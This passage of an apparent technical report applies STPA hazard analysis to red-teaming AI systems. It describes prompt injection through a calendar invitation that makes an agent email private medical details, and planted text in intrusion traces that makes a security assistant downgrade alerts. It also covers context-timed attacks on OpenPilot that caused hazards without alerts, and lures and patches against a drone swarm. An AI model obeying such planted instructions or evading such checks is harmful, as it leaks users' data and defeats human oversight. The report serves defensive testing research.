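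To turn this into an attack scenario, the analyst asks how an adversary could produce the same missing signal. The adversary could forge a low wheel speed, block the true reading, delay it by flooding the connection, or cut power to the sensors. The rest of the scenario stays the same, so most of the red team's work is already done in the safety analysis.

Some loss scenarios contain no UCA. In one, the computer correctly orders the brakes on, but the order never reaches them because an adversary has put the braking system into another mode. In another, the compromised connector changes the address on the calendar agent's email. A tester who records only what the model decides will miss these attacks, so the test also has to record what reaches the mail service.

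Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", without a scenario around them. Such a list doesn't show how causes combine. For example, a calendar invitation with a planted instruction may work only when the user has a private appointment that clashes with a meeting. A red team that tested the invitation on an empty calendar would wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

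### When has an attack succeeded?

A penetration tester, who attacks a computer system with the owner's permission, usually proves success by getting in, for example by taking control of a server, stealing a file or obtaining an account with more privileges than it should have. The planted invitation produces no such proof, because the outsider uses an ordinary calendar feature and the agent sends the email with its own legitimate access.

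*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a definition that covers such cases. An attacker has penetrated a system if they can feasibly make its AI behave in a way that violates an operational objective, under a stated threat model. An operational objective is an outcome the system is there to preserve, and a threat model describes what the attacker can and cannot do. Breaking into a server still counts, as one way of causing the behaviour.

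The paper's example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats, recommends a severity rating for each incident and starts prepared responses. Destructive actions need a person's approval. The objective is that no high-severity incident may be downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

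The attacker has no password and cannot see or change the assistant's instructions or the model. But he can write text that the assistant will later read, because his intrusion leaves traces such as file names, web addresses and email headers. He puts instructions in one of these to make the assistant treat the alert as a false alarm.

The testers decide in advance what will count as failure, such as a severity rating below the threshold for escalation, a summary that omits signs of the intrusion, or a recommendation to close the case. They first run the alert without the attacker's text to confirm that the assistant escalates it. Then they add the text and run the same alert repeatedly, recording the model version, what the assistant retrieved, which tools it called and how the ticket ended up. Allahbakhsh and colleagues present this as a worked example and report no measurements, so it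 doesn't show how often the attack would work.

The scheme needs objectives precise enough to test, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues list writing them as an open research problem. A UCA list is a promising source of such objectives. Part of their objective, rewritten as a UCA, would read: "The assistant closes an incident when the incident is severe and no analyst has confirmed the closure." A tester can check both conditions. The phrase "sufficient evidence" in the original objective is harder to check because two analysts may disagree about what is sufficient, so the testers would have to agree on a definition before the first run.

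The control structure also helps classify the assistant's recommendations. If the assistant can close tickets, closing a severe one is its unsafe control action (UCA). If it can only recommend closure, the recommendation is feedback and the UCA belongs to the analyst who accepts it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count a recommendation to close the case as a failure either way, but the red team would need analysts in the test to find out whether the incident would have gone unanswered.

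### Would every model error count as an attack?

Allahbakhsh and colleagues base their definition of a security finding on behaviour, and they require the tester to show a route that the assumed attacker could use, the behaviour that resulted and the objective that it violated. These requirements exclude language models' routine mistakes, such as a clumsy sentence in a summary or an invented detail with no bearing on escalation.

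They distinguish five possible results of a test, which the calendar agent can illustrate:

- Confirmed penetration: an outsider's invitation repeatedly makes the agent email medical details to Bob.
- Conditional penetration: this happens only under a certain setting, for example if the calendar lists invitations that the user has not accepted.
- Behavioural susceptibility: the invitation changes how the agent words its emails, but no private details get out.
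- Non-security model failure: the agent leaks the details by itself, with no attacker involved.
- No observed penetration: none of the attempts worked, which shows only that these attempts failed under these conditions.

This addresses the worry reasonably well, as long as the testers write their criteria before they see the results. If the objective is just that the agent should be trustworthy, almost any output could count as a violation, and a tester who has seen the results can usually find one.

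The fourth result, however, does not fit easily into a joint analysis of safety and security. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that such errors may be the responsibility of the people in charge of model quality. Yet in the example from Doshi and colleagues, the leak happened without an attacker, and the user's coworkers learned just as much as they would have from an attack. A red team can fairly leave such a leak out of its count of successful attacks, but the UCA should stay on the shared list.

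### A complete test of one command

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a red team could test for the calendar agent's leak. The UCA is that the language model calls `send_email` when the message contains private details that its recipient should not see.

The tester first sets up a context in which the agent has a legitimate reason to write to Bob. The calendar contains a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, Bob attends the meeting but has no right to know about the appointment, and the user has approved a new time. The only remaining step is for the agent to include the private details in its message.

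An attacker could bring that about at several points in the control loop. They could plant an instruction in what `list_events` returns, join the meeting under a false name that makes them look entitled to medical information, or alter the agent's standing instructions. Each method needs its own test. This test uses the first, with an invitation containing text meant to make the agent explain the reason for the change.

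A test case should assume the attacker has only the access the attack needs. Here the attacker can send the user an invitation, which appears in the calendar before the user accepts it. He cannot log in to the account, read the agent's instructions or tamper with its connections. If the attack works under these assumptions, anyone who knows the user's email address could try it. An attack that altered the standing instructions would require far more access, so its success would be less alarming.

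The test succeeds if a recorded call to `send_email` has Bob's address and reveals the appointment. To check this, the tester can give the appointment an invented clinic name and search the messages for it. The model may paraphrase, so the tester must also decide beforehand whether "a health matter" counts as revealing it. The record should show separately whether the mail service accepted the message. If the model made the call and a filter blocked the message, the UCA occurred and the safeguard worked, and the blue team will want to know both.

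### How many runs are enough?

A brake computer that gets the same inputs in the same state will normally do the same thing again, so one run may be enough, but a language model may leak the details in one run and leave them out of the next. If an attack works with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once, the tester needs 59 runs if it works 5 per cent of the time and 299 if it works 1 per cent of the time. The tester has to restore the calendar and clear the agent's memory between runs, or one run may affect the next.

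A low success rate can matter because, as Doshi and colleagues note, a persistent attacker may need only one successful attempt. By the same formula, someone who sends 100 users an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one leak.

The tester also needs runs without the planted invitation, because this agent can leak the appointment unprompted. If it does so in 2 of 60 ordinary runs and in 20 of 60 with the invitation, the invitation almost certainly caused the increase. If it leaks in only 3 of 60 runs with the invitation, the tester has found an unreliable agent but no evidence that the invitation causes leaks.

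Allahbakhsh and colleagues let the number of runs depend on how much the behaviour varies and how serious the consequence would be, and they accept that a single occurrence may be enough when the impact is high. This is sensible for deciding whether to act, but a single occurrence cannot show that a repair worked, because an attack with a 5 per cent success rate will usually fail on the next attempt even without a repair.

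Published success rates often pool results across test cases. *SIRAJ* (2025), a framework that automatically generates attacks on software agents, reports the share of test cases that produce a risky outcome. A score of 50 per cent could mean that half of the tests always succeed, so the blue team can concentrate on those, or that every test succeeds half of the time, so the team has to deal with unreliable behaviour everywhere. Reporting a rate for each unsafe control action, with the number of runs, avoids this ambiguity.

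### Which tests come first

Even a small agent has more UCAs than a red team can test this thoroughly. Since every UCA is linked to a hazard, and through that hazard to a loss, the team can begin with the UCAs that could lead to the losses stakeholders most want to avoid.

For the calendar agent, a leak would normally rank above a wrong meeting time, because a second email can correct the time but can't undo Bob learning about the appointment. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also treat reversibility as part of severity, rating a failure as medium if it misleads a user but can be undone, and as high if it leads to unauthorised action or material harm.

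The team can also count how many UCAs a single attack could cause. A planted invitation could make the agent leak details, announce a change that never happened or leave an attendee uninformed, which are all the kinds of failure in the two context tables. An attacker who tampers with the replies from `update_event` could cause the last two. A forged "success" would lead the agent to announce a change that did not go through, and a forged error would lead it not to announce one that did. The false display name causes only the leak.

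The invitation ranks first on both measures together. The false name ranks second because the one UCA it causes is the most serious, although the tampered replies cause more UCAs. Using a false name also requires less access, since anyone who can join the meeting can choose a name.

The count depends on how finely the analyst has divided the list. For example, the leak fills four rows of the context table but is a single UCA if the analyst merges them, so an attack could rise or fall in the ranking without any change in the system. It is safer to count the different hazards an attack could cause, though this separates the attacks less sharply.

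Once testing starts, testers can use the measured rates to revise the order. A severe UCA that no attempt has caused in 300 runs may deserve less of the remaining time than a milder one that occurs in a third of runs. Allahbakhsh and colleagues likewise want severity ratings to combine probability with consequence, but they consider how to score such findings an unsolved problem. Existing scores for software vulnerabilities do not cover the whole path from an attacker's text to the harm the system then does.

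## Choosing the moment of attack: experiments on driving software

The unsafe situations in a context table arise by themselves on the road and pass within seconds, so an attacker could use the table to decide when to interfere. Homa Alemzadeh's research group at the University of Virginia tested whether this works better than attacking at random. Their target was OpenPilot, an open-source program from Comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong.

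### Four rules for when a command is unsafe

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) report the clearest of these tests in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. They started from three hazards: the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, stops for no reason, or leaves its lane. They then wrote four rules, in the style of *An STPA Primer*, for when a command would lead to one of these hazards.

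| Command | Context in which it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Headway time is at or below a safe limit, and the car is closing on the vehicle ahead | Too close to the vehicle ahead |
| Slow down | Headway time is above the safe limit, the car is not closing on the vehicle ahead, and its speed is above a threshold | Stopping for no reason |
| Steer left | The left edge of the lane is within 10 centimetres, and speed is above a threshold | Leaving the lane |
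| Steer right | The right edge of the lane is within 10 centimetres, and speed is above a threshold | Leaving the lane |

Headway time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, and the safe limit is between two and three seconds. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another, has a headway time of 1.9 seconds. Accelerating is unsafe if the vehicle ahead is travelling at 35 miles an hour, but the rule against accelerating does not apply if that vehicle is at the same distance and pulling away at a speed of 70.

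The attack program monitored the car's state and, when one of these contexts arose, interfered using the command in the matching rule. All four rules concern commands that are dangerous when given, so they don't cover failures to give a needed command, such as not braking behind a slowing car.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the time-to-hazard, the time from the start of the interference to the hazard. Anyone trying to prevent the hazard has to notice and correct the problem within that time. Their simulated driver starts to act 2.5 seconds after noticing something wrong, so it cannot prevent a hazard that occurs in 1.5 seconds but might prevent one that takes five.

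### The 2022 experiment

In the simulator, OpenPilot's car travelled at 60 miles an hour and approached another vehicle from 50, 70 or 100 metres away. In the four scenarios, the vehicle ahead held a speed of 35 miles an hour, held 50, slowed from 50 to 35, or sped up from 35 to 50. The six attack types were accelerating, slowing down, steering left, steering right, and steering combined with either accelerating or slowing down. With 20 repeats of every combination, each strategy took 1,440 runs of up to 50 seconds.

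Zhou and colleagues compared their full method with three strategies that chose the attack's start time, its duration or both at random. They ran 14,400 trials of the strategy that randomized both, to cover more of the possible start times and durations. They also ran their method with fixed command values to see what adjusting the values contributed.

| Start | Duration | Command values | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
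|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Chosen by the rules | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Chosen by the rules | Chosen by context | Fixed | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Chosen by the rules | Chosen by context | Adjusted to stay within safety limits | 83.4% | 44.5% |

No run without an attack ended in a hazard, so the attacks caused all the hazards. The full method caused 1,201 hazards, and OpenPilot gave no alert for 1,197 of them. Its forward collision warning never sounded.

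### How much did timing contribute?

The full method caused hazards about twice as often as the fully random strategy, but the two differ in start, duration and command values. Comparing the fully random strategy with the one that used a rule-chosen start and a random duration isolates the effect of the start, because both drew durations from the same range and used the same command values. The strategy with the rule-chosen start caused hazards less often, at 26.9 per cent against 39.8 per cent for the fully random one. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this, and they report only totals for the random strategies, so readers cannot tell which attack types were responsible.

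The large improvement came when context also determined how long the attack lasted, which raised the hazard rate from 26.9 to 76.6 per cent. Random attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds. In the context-guided runs, acceleration took an average of 3.3 seconds to cause a hazard with fixed values and 5.0 seconds with adjusted ones, and slowing the car took between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds. Many of the random attacks therefore probably stopped too soon to cause a hazard. Among attacks with a random start, making every one last 2.5 seconds raised the rate from 39.8 to 53.5 per cent.

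The experiment therefore lacks a comparison between rule-chosen and random starts for attacks allowed to last equally long. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 76.6 per cent came from the rules and how much from letting the attack continue.

Timing matters for some commands. Zhou and colleagues plotted the start and duration of a sample of acceleration attacks and found that only those that started after about 24 seconds and lasted at least 1.5 seconds caused a hazard. Earlier than that, the road ahead was clear enough for the car to speed up harmlessly. But a car can leave its lane at almost any moment, and four of the six attack types involved steering, which may be why random timing did as well as it did overall.

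Adjusting the command values raised the hazard rate from 76.6 to 83.4 per cent and cut the number of runs with alerts from 142 to 4, but it also lowered the accident rate from 55.0 to 44.5 per cent. Of the full method's 1,201 hazards, 471 came from attacks that slowed the car, and none of those ended in a collision. A needless stop is rightly a hazard in STPA, because in the worst case a lorry is close behind. Still, a red team that reported only hazards would make the adjusted attack look more damaging, even though it caused fewer crashes in these runs.

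The number of runs also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 1,440 runs cover only 72 combinations of scenario, distance and attack type, each repeated 20 times, and for some attacks the repeats may have added little. Acceleration attacks caused a hazard in 200 of 240 runs with fixed values and 160 of 240 with adjusted ones. Both counts are multiples of 20, as they would be if every repeat of a combination ended the same way.

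### A driver who never looks at the road

The simulated driver prevented only one hazard caused by the full method. It reacted only to OpenPilot's alarms, to braking, acceleration or steering beyond set limits, and to a speed more than 10 per cent above the cruising speed. The full method kept its commands within similar limits, so the simulated driver was bound to miss nearly all of them. A real driver might brake simply because the car in front was getting close.

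The driver noticed more when the attack used fixed values. He prevented the original hazard in 83.3 per cent of the acceleration runs, but his response created new hazards in 66.7 per cent, because braking hard may stop the car in the middle of its lane. He prevented none of the steering hazards, which occurred in 1.63 seconds or less on average.

That last result depends on the simulated driver's assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how long drivers take to resume control from automation, found a similar average of 2.72 seconds across studies, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

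Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), including Zhou and Alemzadeh, varied the driver's reaction time in a simulation of a newer version of OpenPilot, in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. Their attacks worked through what the camera saw, and their simulated driver also watched the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance to the lane lines. Against steering attacks, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5 per cent of accidents, compared with 48.3 per cent at 2.5 seconds and 40 per cent at 3.5 seconds. Steering attacks are hard for a driver to stop, though perhaps less hard than the 2022 experiment suggested.

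### Adding emergency braking

The 2022 simulation also lacked automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is close. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the absence of encryption, intrusion detection and the safety checks in the device that connects OpenPilot to the car.

The group later added the emergency braking that its first simulation had left out. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) retested the 2022 strategy, this time only on forward collisions. It succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs without emergency braking and in 20.3 per cent with it, so most of its success against the cruise control had depended on the absence of that safeguard.

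Emergency braking prevents far fewer accidents when the attack also corrupts its sensor data. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it prevented every accident caused by false distance readings when it had its own sensor, but only 19.2 per cent when it relied on the same corrupted readings as the cruise control. Even with its own sensor, it prevented only about 41 per cent of accidents caused by steering attacks. A red team that ranked its tests by the 2022 results would need to move steering up and acceleration down for a car whose emergency braking has its own sensor.

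Chen and colleagues also ran their scenarios without an attack. When the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop, their version of OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs, so a crash in that scenario is weak evidence that an attack works.

### Other comparisons with random timing

Alemzadeh's group had tried the same idea with accidental faults four years before the attack experiment. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, used STPA to guide fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors to see how a system responds. They drew OpenPilot's control structure, built context tables for its commands, and fed the software faulty radar, camera and car-sensor data when one of the dangerous contexts in the tables arose. For comparison, they injected the same number of faults into the same places at random times.

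The guided and random approaches each had 5,640 planned injections across five driving scenarios. In the guided runs, the chosen context arose for only 3,678 injections, and 1,316 of these (35.8 per cent) caused a hazard. Almost all the random injections took effect, and 1,634 of the 5,640 (29.0 per cent) caused a hazard. Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that the guided approach covers hazards relatively better, but say that more experiments are needed to check this.

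Their conclusion holds only if one ignores the guided runs in which nothing happened. Across all 5,640 planned injections, the guided approach found a hazard in 23.3 per cent of runs, a lower share than random timing. The empty runs matter more to a tester, who has to spend computing time on them, than to an attacker, who can wait for another day. There were 1,962 of them, and at about four and a half minutes each they took roughly six days of computing.

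The results also varied by fault. Simulated rain on the camera image caused a hazard in 92.9 per cent of the guided injections that took effect, against 67.5 per cent at random times. But when the radar stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, the guided rate was 8.3 per cent and the random rate 32.5 per cent. Duration may again be part of the reason, because a guided fault lasted only as long as its context, while a random fault continued to the end of the run. This favoured random timing, whereas in 2022 the difference in duration favoured the rules.

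The rules showed their largest advantage in the 2023 study of cruise control. Zhou, Chen and colleagues disturbed the camera image by the same method in two sets of 1,000 runs, without emergency braking or a driver. Attacks timed by context succeeded in every run, while attacks timed at random succeeded in 3.5 per cent. The random attacks again lasted no more than 2.5 seconds, so the difference reflects duration as well as timing. The result still fits the earlier finding about acceleration, which is harmless unless there is something ahead to hit.

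Good timing alone was rarely enough for an attack to succeed. When the same study kept the context-based timing but replaced the calculated disturbance with random noise, the success rate was 0.7 per cent.

A recent experiment separates these two influences better. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted a few bits of the neural network that OpenPilot uses to interpret the road. Cosmic radiation or an attacker can cause such errors, which persist once they are in memory, so the experiment avoids the short, random durations that complicated the earlier comparisons. Zhao and colleagues varied both which bits they changed and when, and ran 400 simulated drives with their full method.

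When the bits were carefully chosen, using STPA rules to choose the moment of attack raised the rate of forward hazards from 31 to 42.25 per cent and the rate of lane departures from 68 to 76 per cent. The average time-to-hazard fell from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds, which leaves a driver much less time to respond. Accident rates changed little, with forward collisions rising from 21.5 to 24.5 per cent and side collisions from 59 to 61 per cent, and these differences could be due to chance.

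The gain is modest partly because the random alternative was already good. Zhao and colleagues drew its start times from a period when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. A tester who knows to choose such a period already has most of the first rule, so the full set of rules adds less than it would to a blind guess.

Zhao and colleagues' headline figure, 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative, mostly reflects the choice of bits. It matches the sum of the full method's two hazard rates, 118.25, divided by the same sum for the best alternative with random timing, 4. Even with random timing, their method of choosing bits gives a sum of 99, almost 25 times the alternative's. Under one of the weaker methods of choosing bits, forward hazards fell from 3.0 to 1.5 per cent with context-based timing, although Zhao and colleagues write that such timing consistently increased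 hazards under every method.

All these comparisons used OpenPilot in simulation, and the three attack studies relied mainly on version 0.8.9. Zhao and colleagues also ran two scenarios on a much newer version, 0.10.3, where the full method caused forward hazards in 35 per cent of runs and lane departures in 50 per cent. They did not test random timing on that version, so the results show that it is vulnerable but not whether the rules helped. Zhou and colleagues expect their rules to apply to any driver-assistance program with the same functions. That seems likely for the headway rule, which describes traffic more than software, but the success rates could be quite different in other programs.

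Together, the experiments support using the rules to time attacks that depend on other traffic, especially acceleration attacks. For steering attacks and long-lasting faults, the rules have a smaller advantage over a sensible guess, and sometimes none.

### Attacks found by machine learning

A red team can train a model to predict which interference will be dangerous, instead of writing rules. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to two self-driving systems, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu. The paper's tool, DriveFI, estimates how a fault in one part of the software would affect the car's motion a moment later. It does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each variable depends on others.

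DriveFI looks for faults that would turn a safe situation into an unsafe one. A situation is safe if the distance the car can travel without hitting anything is greater than the distance it needs to stop. Simulating all 98,400 faults the researchers listed would have taken 615 days, but the tool picked out 561 as critical in less than four hours. When the researchers injected these, 460 (82 per cent) caused a hazard. The hazards arose in only 68 of 7,200 moments of driving, so timing mattered a great deal here too.

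By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. That contrast exaggerates the benefit of the search, because the random experiments included single-bit errors in the processor, and fewer than 2 per cent of those led to a wrong driving command. The faults that DriveFI selected were much more severe, since they set a software module's output to its minimum or maximum value.

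The success rate of 82 per cent is close to the 83.4 per cent that Zhou and colleagues reported for their rules, but the similarity means little because the studies used different systems, faults and definitions of a hazard, and neither ran the other's method. Zhou and colleagues argue that learned approaches need a lot of data from random experiments to be useful, while an analyst can write rules from general knowledge of how such a system works. However, a learned model may find a dangerous combination that the analyst did not think to put in the table.

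The approaches overlap. Jha and colleagues still had to specify what counts as safe and how the software's modules affect one another, which is much of what an analyst records in the first two steps of STPA. A red team could therefore take the hazards and control structure from STPA and use a learned model to search for the faults.

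## Attacking without the diagram: a war game over a drone system

In the OpenPilot experiments, the attackers could read the program's source code and follow the car's state in real time. Most adversaries know much less. They can usually find out what a system is for, but they are not given a diagram of its controllers. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe an exercise in which a red team planned its attacks without such a diagram. All three work at the SEI, and their March 2026 talk appears to be the only public account of the exercise.

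### A base, a swarm and two teams

In the scenario, a military base uses a swarm of drones to watch its perimeter. One human operator can supervise the whole swarm because software handles most tasks. The operator tells a software agent what the drones should achieve. The agent sends mission commands through a tool server, which connects it to the programs it can call, and a flight control system turns those commands into movements. A computer-vision model searches the sensor data for people and objects. The operator receives alerts and status reports.

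The blue team knew this structure and applied STPA-Sec in the usual way, to anticipate attacks and choose mitigations (measures that prevent an attack or limit its damage). The red team had only black-box knowledge, meaning it knew what the system did but not how its parts were arranged. The exercise tested how well the blue team could choose effective mitigations and how far the red team could achieve its aims.

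Walsh and colleagues contrast this with the traditional division of work, in which blue installs the protective measures a standard prescribes and red looks for ways round them. In their version, blue designs the system to enforce constraints, and red designs attacks that cause the most harmful behaviour. They adopted the idea partly in response to Sinha and colleagues' complaint that AI red teams test the model and neglect the system.

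### How red changed the four steps

Blue began by listing the losses it had to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At this step, red chooses the losses and hazards that the attacker wants to cause. In principle that makes the list shorter, since a spy, for example, may have no interest in destroying equipment. In this exercise red chose the same four losses as blue, so the step did not shorten the list.

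The two teams listed the losses in different orders. Blue listed loss of life or injury first, then equipment, the mission of defending the base, and sensitive information. Red listed sensitive information first, then the mission, life or injury, and equipment. Walsh and colleagues point out the difference but do not say that the order is a ranking. If it is, a blue team that worked down its own list could run out of time before it reached what the attacker wanted most.

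In the second step, the blue team drew the control structure. The red team could not, so it worked out what any system with this mission would have to do and drew those functions in a diagram called a conceptual architecture.

The third step was nearly the same for both teams. Each listed unsafe control actions that could lead to its hazards, but the red team had incomplete knowledge, so some of the actions it listed might involve commands the real system does not have.

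In the fourth step, both teams looked for attacks that could cause the unsafe control actions. Blue prioritized mitigations that would work against many scenarios, and Red prioritized attacks that would work on many possible designs. Draining the battery, for example, threatens almost any small drone, but an instruction painted on a wall can only work if the system contains a language model that receives text from the camera.

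Red also had to identify the reconnaissance it would need, either to reduce its uncertainty or to carry out the attack. Suppose an attack depends on the drones leaving their route to inspect anything unusual. An attacker could test this by leaving a warm object near the fence one night and watching whether a drone turned towards it. An ordinary STPA-Sec analysis has no equivalent reconnaissance step, because a defender can look up how the drones behave.

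### Inferring a system from its mission

Red built the conceptual architecture using a method from Poh's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures*, which Leveson supervised at MIT. Poh intended the method for designers rather than attackers, to help them build safety into a system before deciding what its components would be.

Poh's case study is air traffic management for small aircraft that carry passengers or cargo on demand within a city. In a talk on the same work, *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (2025), he follows one example from hazard analysis to design. The analyst starts with an abstract control structure in which a single box represents all of air traffic management. One unsafe control action is that air traffic management does not coordinate aircraft when a collision is imminent.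 This could happen because it has information about the conflict but is busy handling others.

The analyst turns this scenario into requirements. Air traffic management must coordinate aircraft to resolve any conflict it identifies, and it must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage. Poh calls such requirements solution-neutral, because they state what the system must do but not how it will do it or which component will be responsible.

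Next, the analyst sorts the requirements. Some describe a decision to be made, and each of these becomes a responsibility, such as preventing conflicts. Others restrict how that decision is made, such as a requirement that whoever prevents conflicts must make sure aircraft have received their new instructions. From the responsibility and its restrictions, the analyst works out the process model, commands and feedback needed, which here include the planned paths of the aircraft, changes to those paths and a confirmation from each aircraft.

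Two rules then connect the responsibilities. Feedback comes from whichever one already has the required information, and a command goes to whichever one has to take it into account. The result looks like an ordinary control structure, except that its boxes contain responsibilities instead of people and machines.

The designer decides who will hold each responsibility only after this. For example, a centre on the ground could prevent conflicts, or the aircraft could do it themselves. If *n* responsibilities can each go to one of *m* controllers, there are *m*^*n* possible arrangements. In Poh's example, four responsibilities and three controllers allow 3^4 = 81 arrangements, and more if controllers can share a responsibility.

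This is why a design method is useful to an attacker. An outsider cannot know which of the 81 arrangements the owner chose, but all of them contain the same four responsibilities. The red team therefore stopped at the conceptual architecture and looked for attacks on what it contained. Like a designer at the start of a project, the red team had to work without details that a designer would still be free to choose. But the owner had already decided them in private, so the red team could guess them wrong.

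Poh also has designers write down the assumptions behind their decisions and check that those assumptions stay valid. A red team could do much the same with its own assumptions about the target, using reconnaissance to check each one.

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, an MIT thesis that predates Poh's, set out a way to find hazards before a design exists. The method is to analyse a concept of operations, a description of how people intend to use a system. Attackers can often piece together a similar description from news reports, sales material and observation from a distance.

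### What red got right

The red team inferred five responsibilities for the drone system:

- determine the mission plan
- avoid obstacles and other aircraft
- translate the plan into actions
- direct the drone along its route while keeping it stable
- recognise and remember information that it should report.

It connected them with commands such as "fly to waypoint" and "return to base", and with feedback such as the drone's position, event alerts and system health notices. The last responsibility illustrates the reasoning. People who rely on drones to defend a base need to know about intruders, so something must recognise intruders, someone must have specified what to look for, and the findings must reach a person. Red did not need to know whether a vision model, a motion detector or a guard at a screen recognised them.

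Walsh and colleagues compared red's diagram with blue's control structure and found all five responsibilities red had inferred in the real design. This is the most direct evidence that the inference worked, though the list is fairly general. It would fit most surveillance drones, which makes it easy to infer but limits how much an attacker learns from it. The comparison also doesn't show whether red found every responsibility the system had, only that it invented none.

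The hazards matched closely too.

| Blue's hazards | Red's corresponding hazard |
|---|---|
| A drone is too close to another object in flight | A drone is too close to another aircraft |
| A drone is too close to terrain | A drone is too close to the ground or to objects |
| The system reports enemy activity that is not there; the system misses enemy activity | A drone cannot accurately collect and report mission data |
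| The system sends information over an insecure channel; the system releases information to someone unauthorised | A drone cannot protect mission data |
| An adversary captures a drone | A malicious person gets physical access to a drone |
| None | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues explain the overlap by noting that hazards do not depend on how engineers implement a system. For example, a drone that flies too close to a helicopter is dangerous whatever software it runs. Anyone who knows the mission and the likely losses can therefore work out most of the hazards.

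Only red listed an uncontrollable drone as a hazard, and the talk marks this as one that blue missed. The omission may be less serious than it sounds, because an uncontrollable drone does harm by hitting something, falling into the wrong hands or leaving part of the perimeter unwatched, and blue had a hazard for each of these. An analyst could reasonably treat loss of control as a cause of those hazards. A separate entry is still useful because it prompts the team to ask how a drone could stop responding to commands, and red's list of attacks includes radio jamming and an attempt to leave a drone unable to navigate.

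However, an attacker cannot tell where to strike from a responsibility alone. Poh compared a centralised and a decentralised way of preventing collisions, which differ only in whether the ground or the aircraft hold that responsibility. He found 19 benefits and trade-offs between them, whereas the existing literature had identified nine. One was how vulnerable course changes are to communication errors. An attacker who knew only the conceptual architecture would not know which of these weaknesses the target had.

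The drone system has the same limitation. If its vision model runs on a computer at the base, jamming the radio link could stop it from detecting anyone. If the model runs on the drone, it will still detect an intruder during the jamming, but the alert may be delayed. The responsibility is the same in both designs, so an attacker planning how long to jam the link has to find out which one the base uses.

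Good inference also depends on the team's expertise. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, used a similar approach for defence. They thought of a data centre as a "factory", which let them make design choices that did not depend on a particular architecture. They concluded that refining such a general model accurately requires subject experts. A red team that knew little about drones would presumably produce a poorer conceptual architecture, however carefully it followed the steps.

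### One missed alert, three attacks

The talk takes one unsafe control action from the list, in which the drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified individual is present, and follows it through three attacks.

In the first attack, the intruders dress as the base's own soldiers. Red reasoned that a system on a working base must have some way to ignore friendly forces, since it must not raise an alert every time a soldier walks past, and that an intruder could try to pass as a soldier. This needs no knowledge of the software. Blue's mitigation, already in place, was to have its soldiers wear AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read as identification numbers. Walsh and colleagues record that the attack fails.

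That verdict is reasonable for a disguise alone. But an AprilTag is a visible pattern that contains no secret, so an intruder who photographed one could print a copy. The system would then need some other way to notice that the same soldier appeared to be in two places. Reconnaissance could therefore make the failed attack promising.

The second attack uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model misclassify images. Intruders wearing suitable patches might go undetected. To mitigate this, Blue considered adding examples of such attacks to the model's training data (adversarial training) and processing the images to make patches less effective. The teams could not settle the outcome by argument, and the verdict is that practical red teaming is required. The result would depend on factors such as how the patch looks from a moving drone in poor light, which only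 a test with the actual model and camera can show.

The third attack lures the drone off its planned route without attacking the vision model. The drone automatically investigates "ambiguous signatures", the talk's term for signs that might be an intruder. The attacker creates such signs in one place and enters the base in another. Blue has no mitigation, and the attack succeeds.

In this case every component works as its designers intended. The vision model correctly classifies the signature as ambiguous, and taking a closer look is sensible. The drone issues no alert about the real intruder because the drone is somewhere else. A team that tested only the vision model could make it more accurate on images of people without reducing this risk.

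The attack also shows how much Red can infer from the mission. A surveillance drone has to recognise intruders, but it does not have to leave its route to do so. Its designers might have had it circle back later or call a second drone. Red could guess that a drone would leave its route to investigate, since this is a natural design choice, but an attacker would need to observe the swarm before relying on that guess.

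### Twenty-one attacks

Red identified 21 potential attacks in all. The talk classifies them in three ways.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had blue anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 yes, 7 partly, 11 no |

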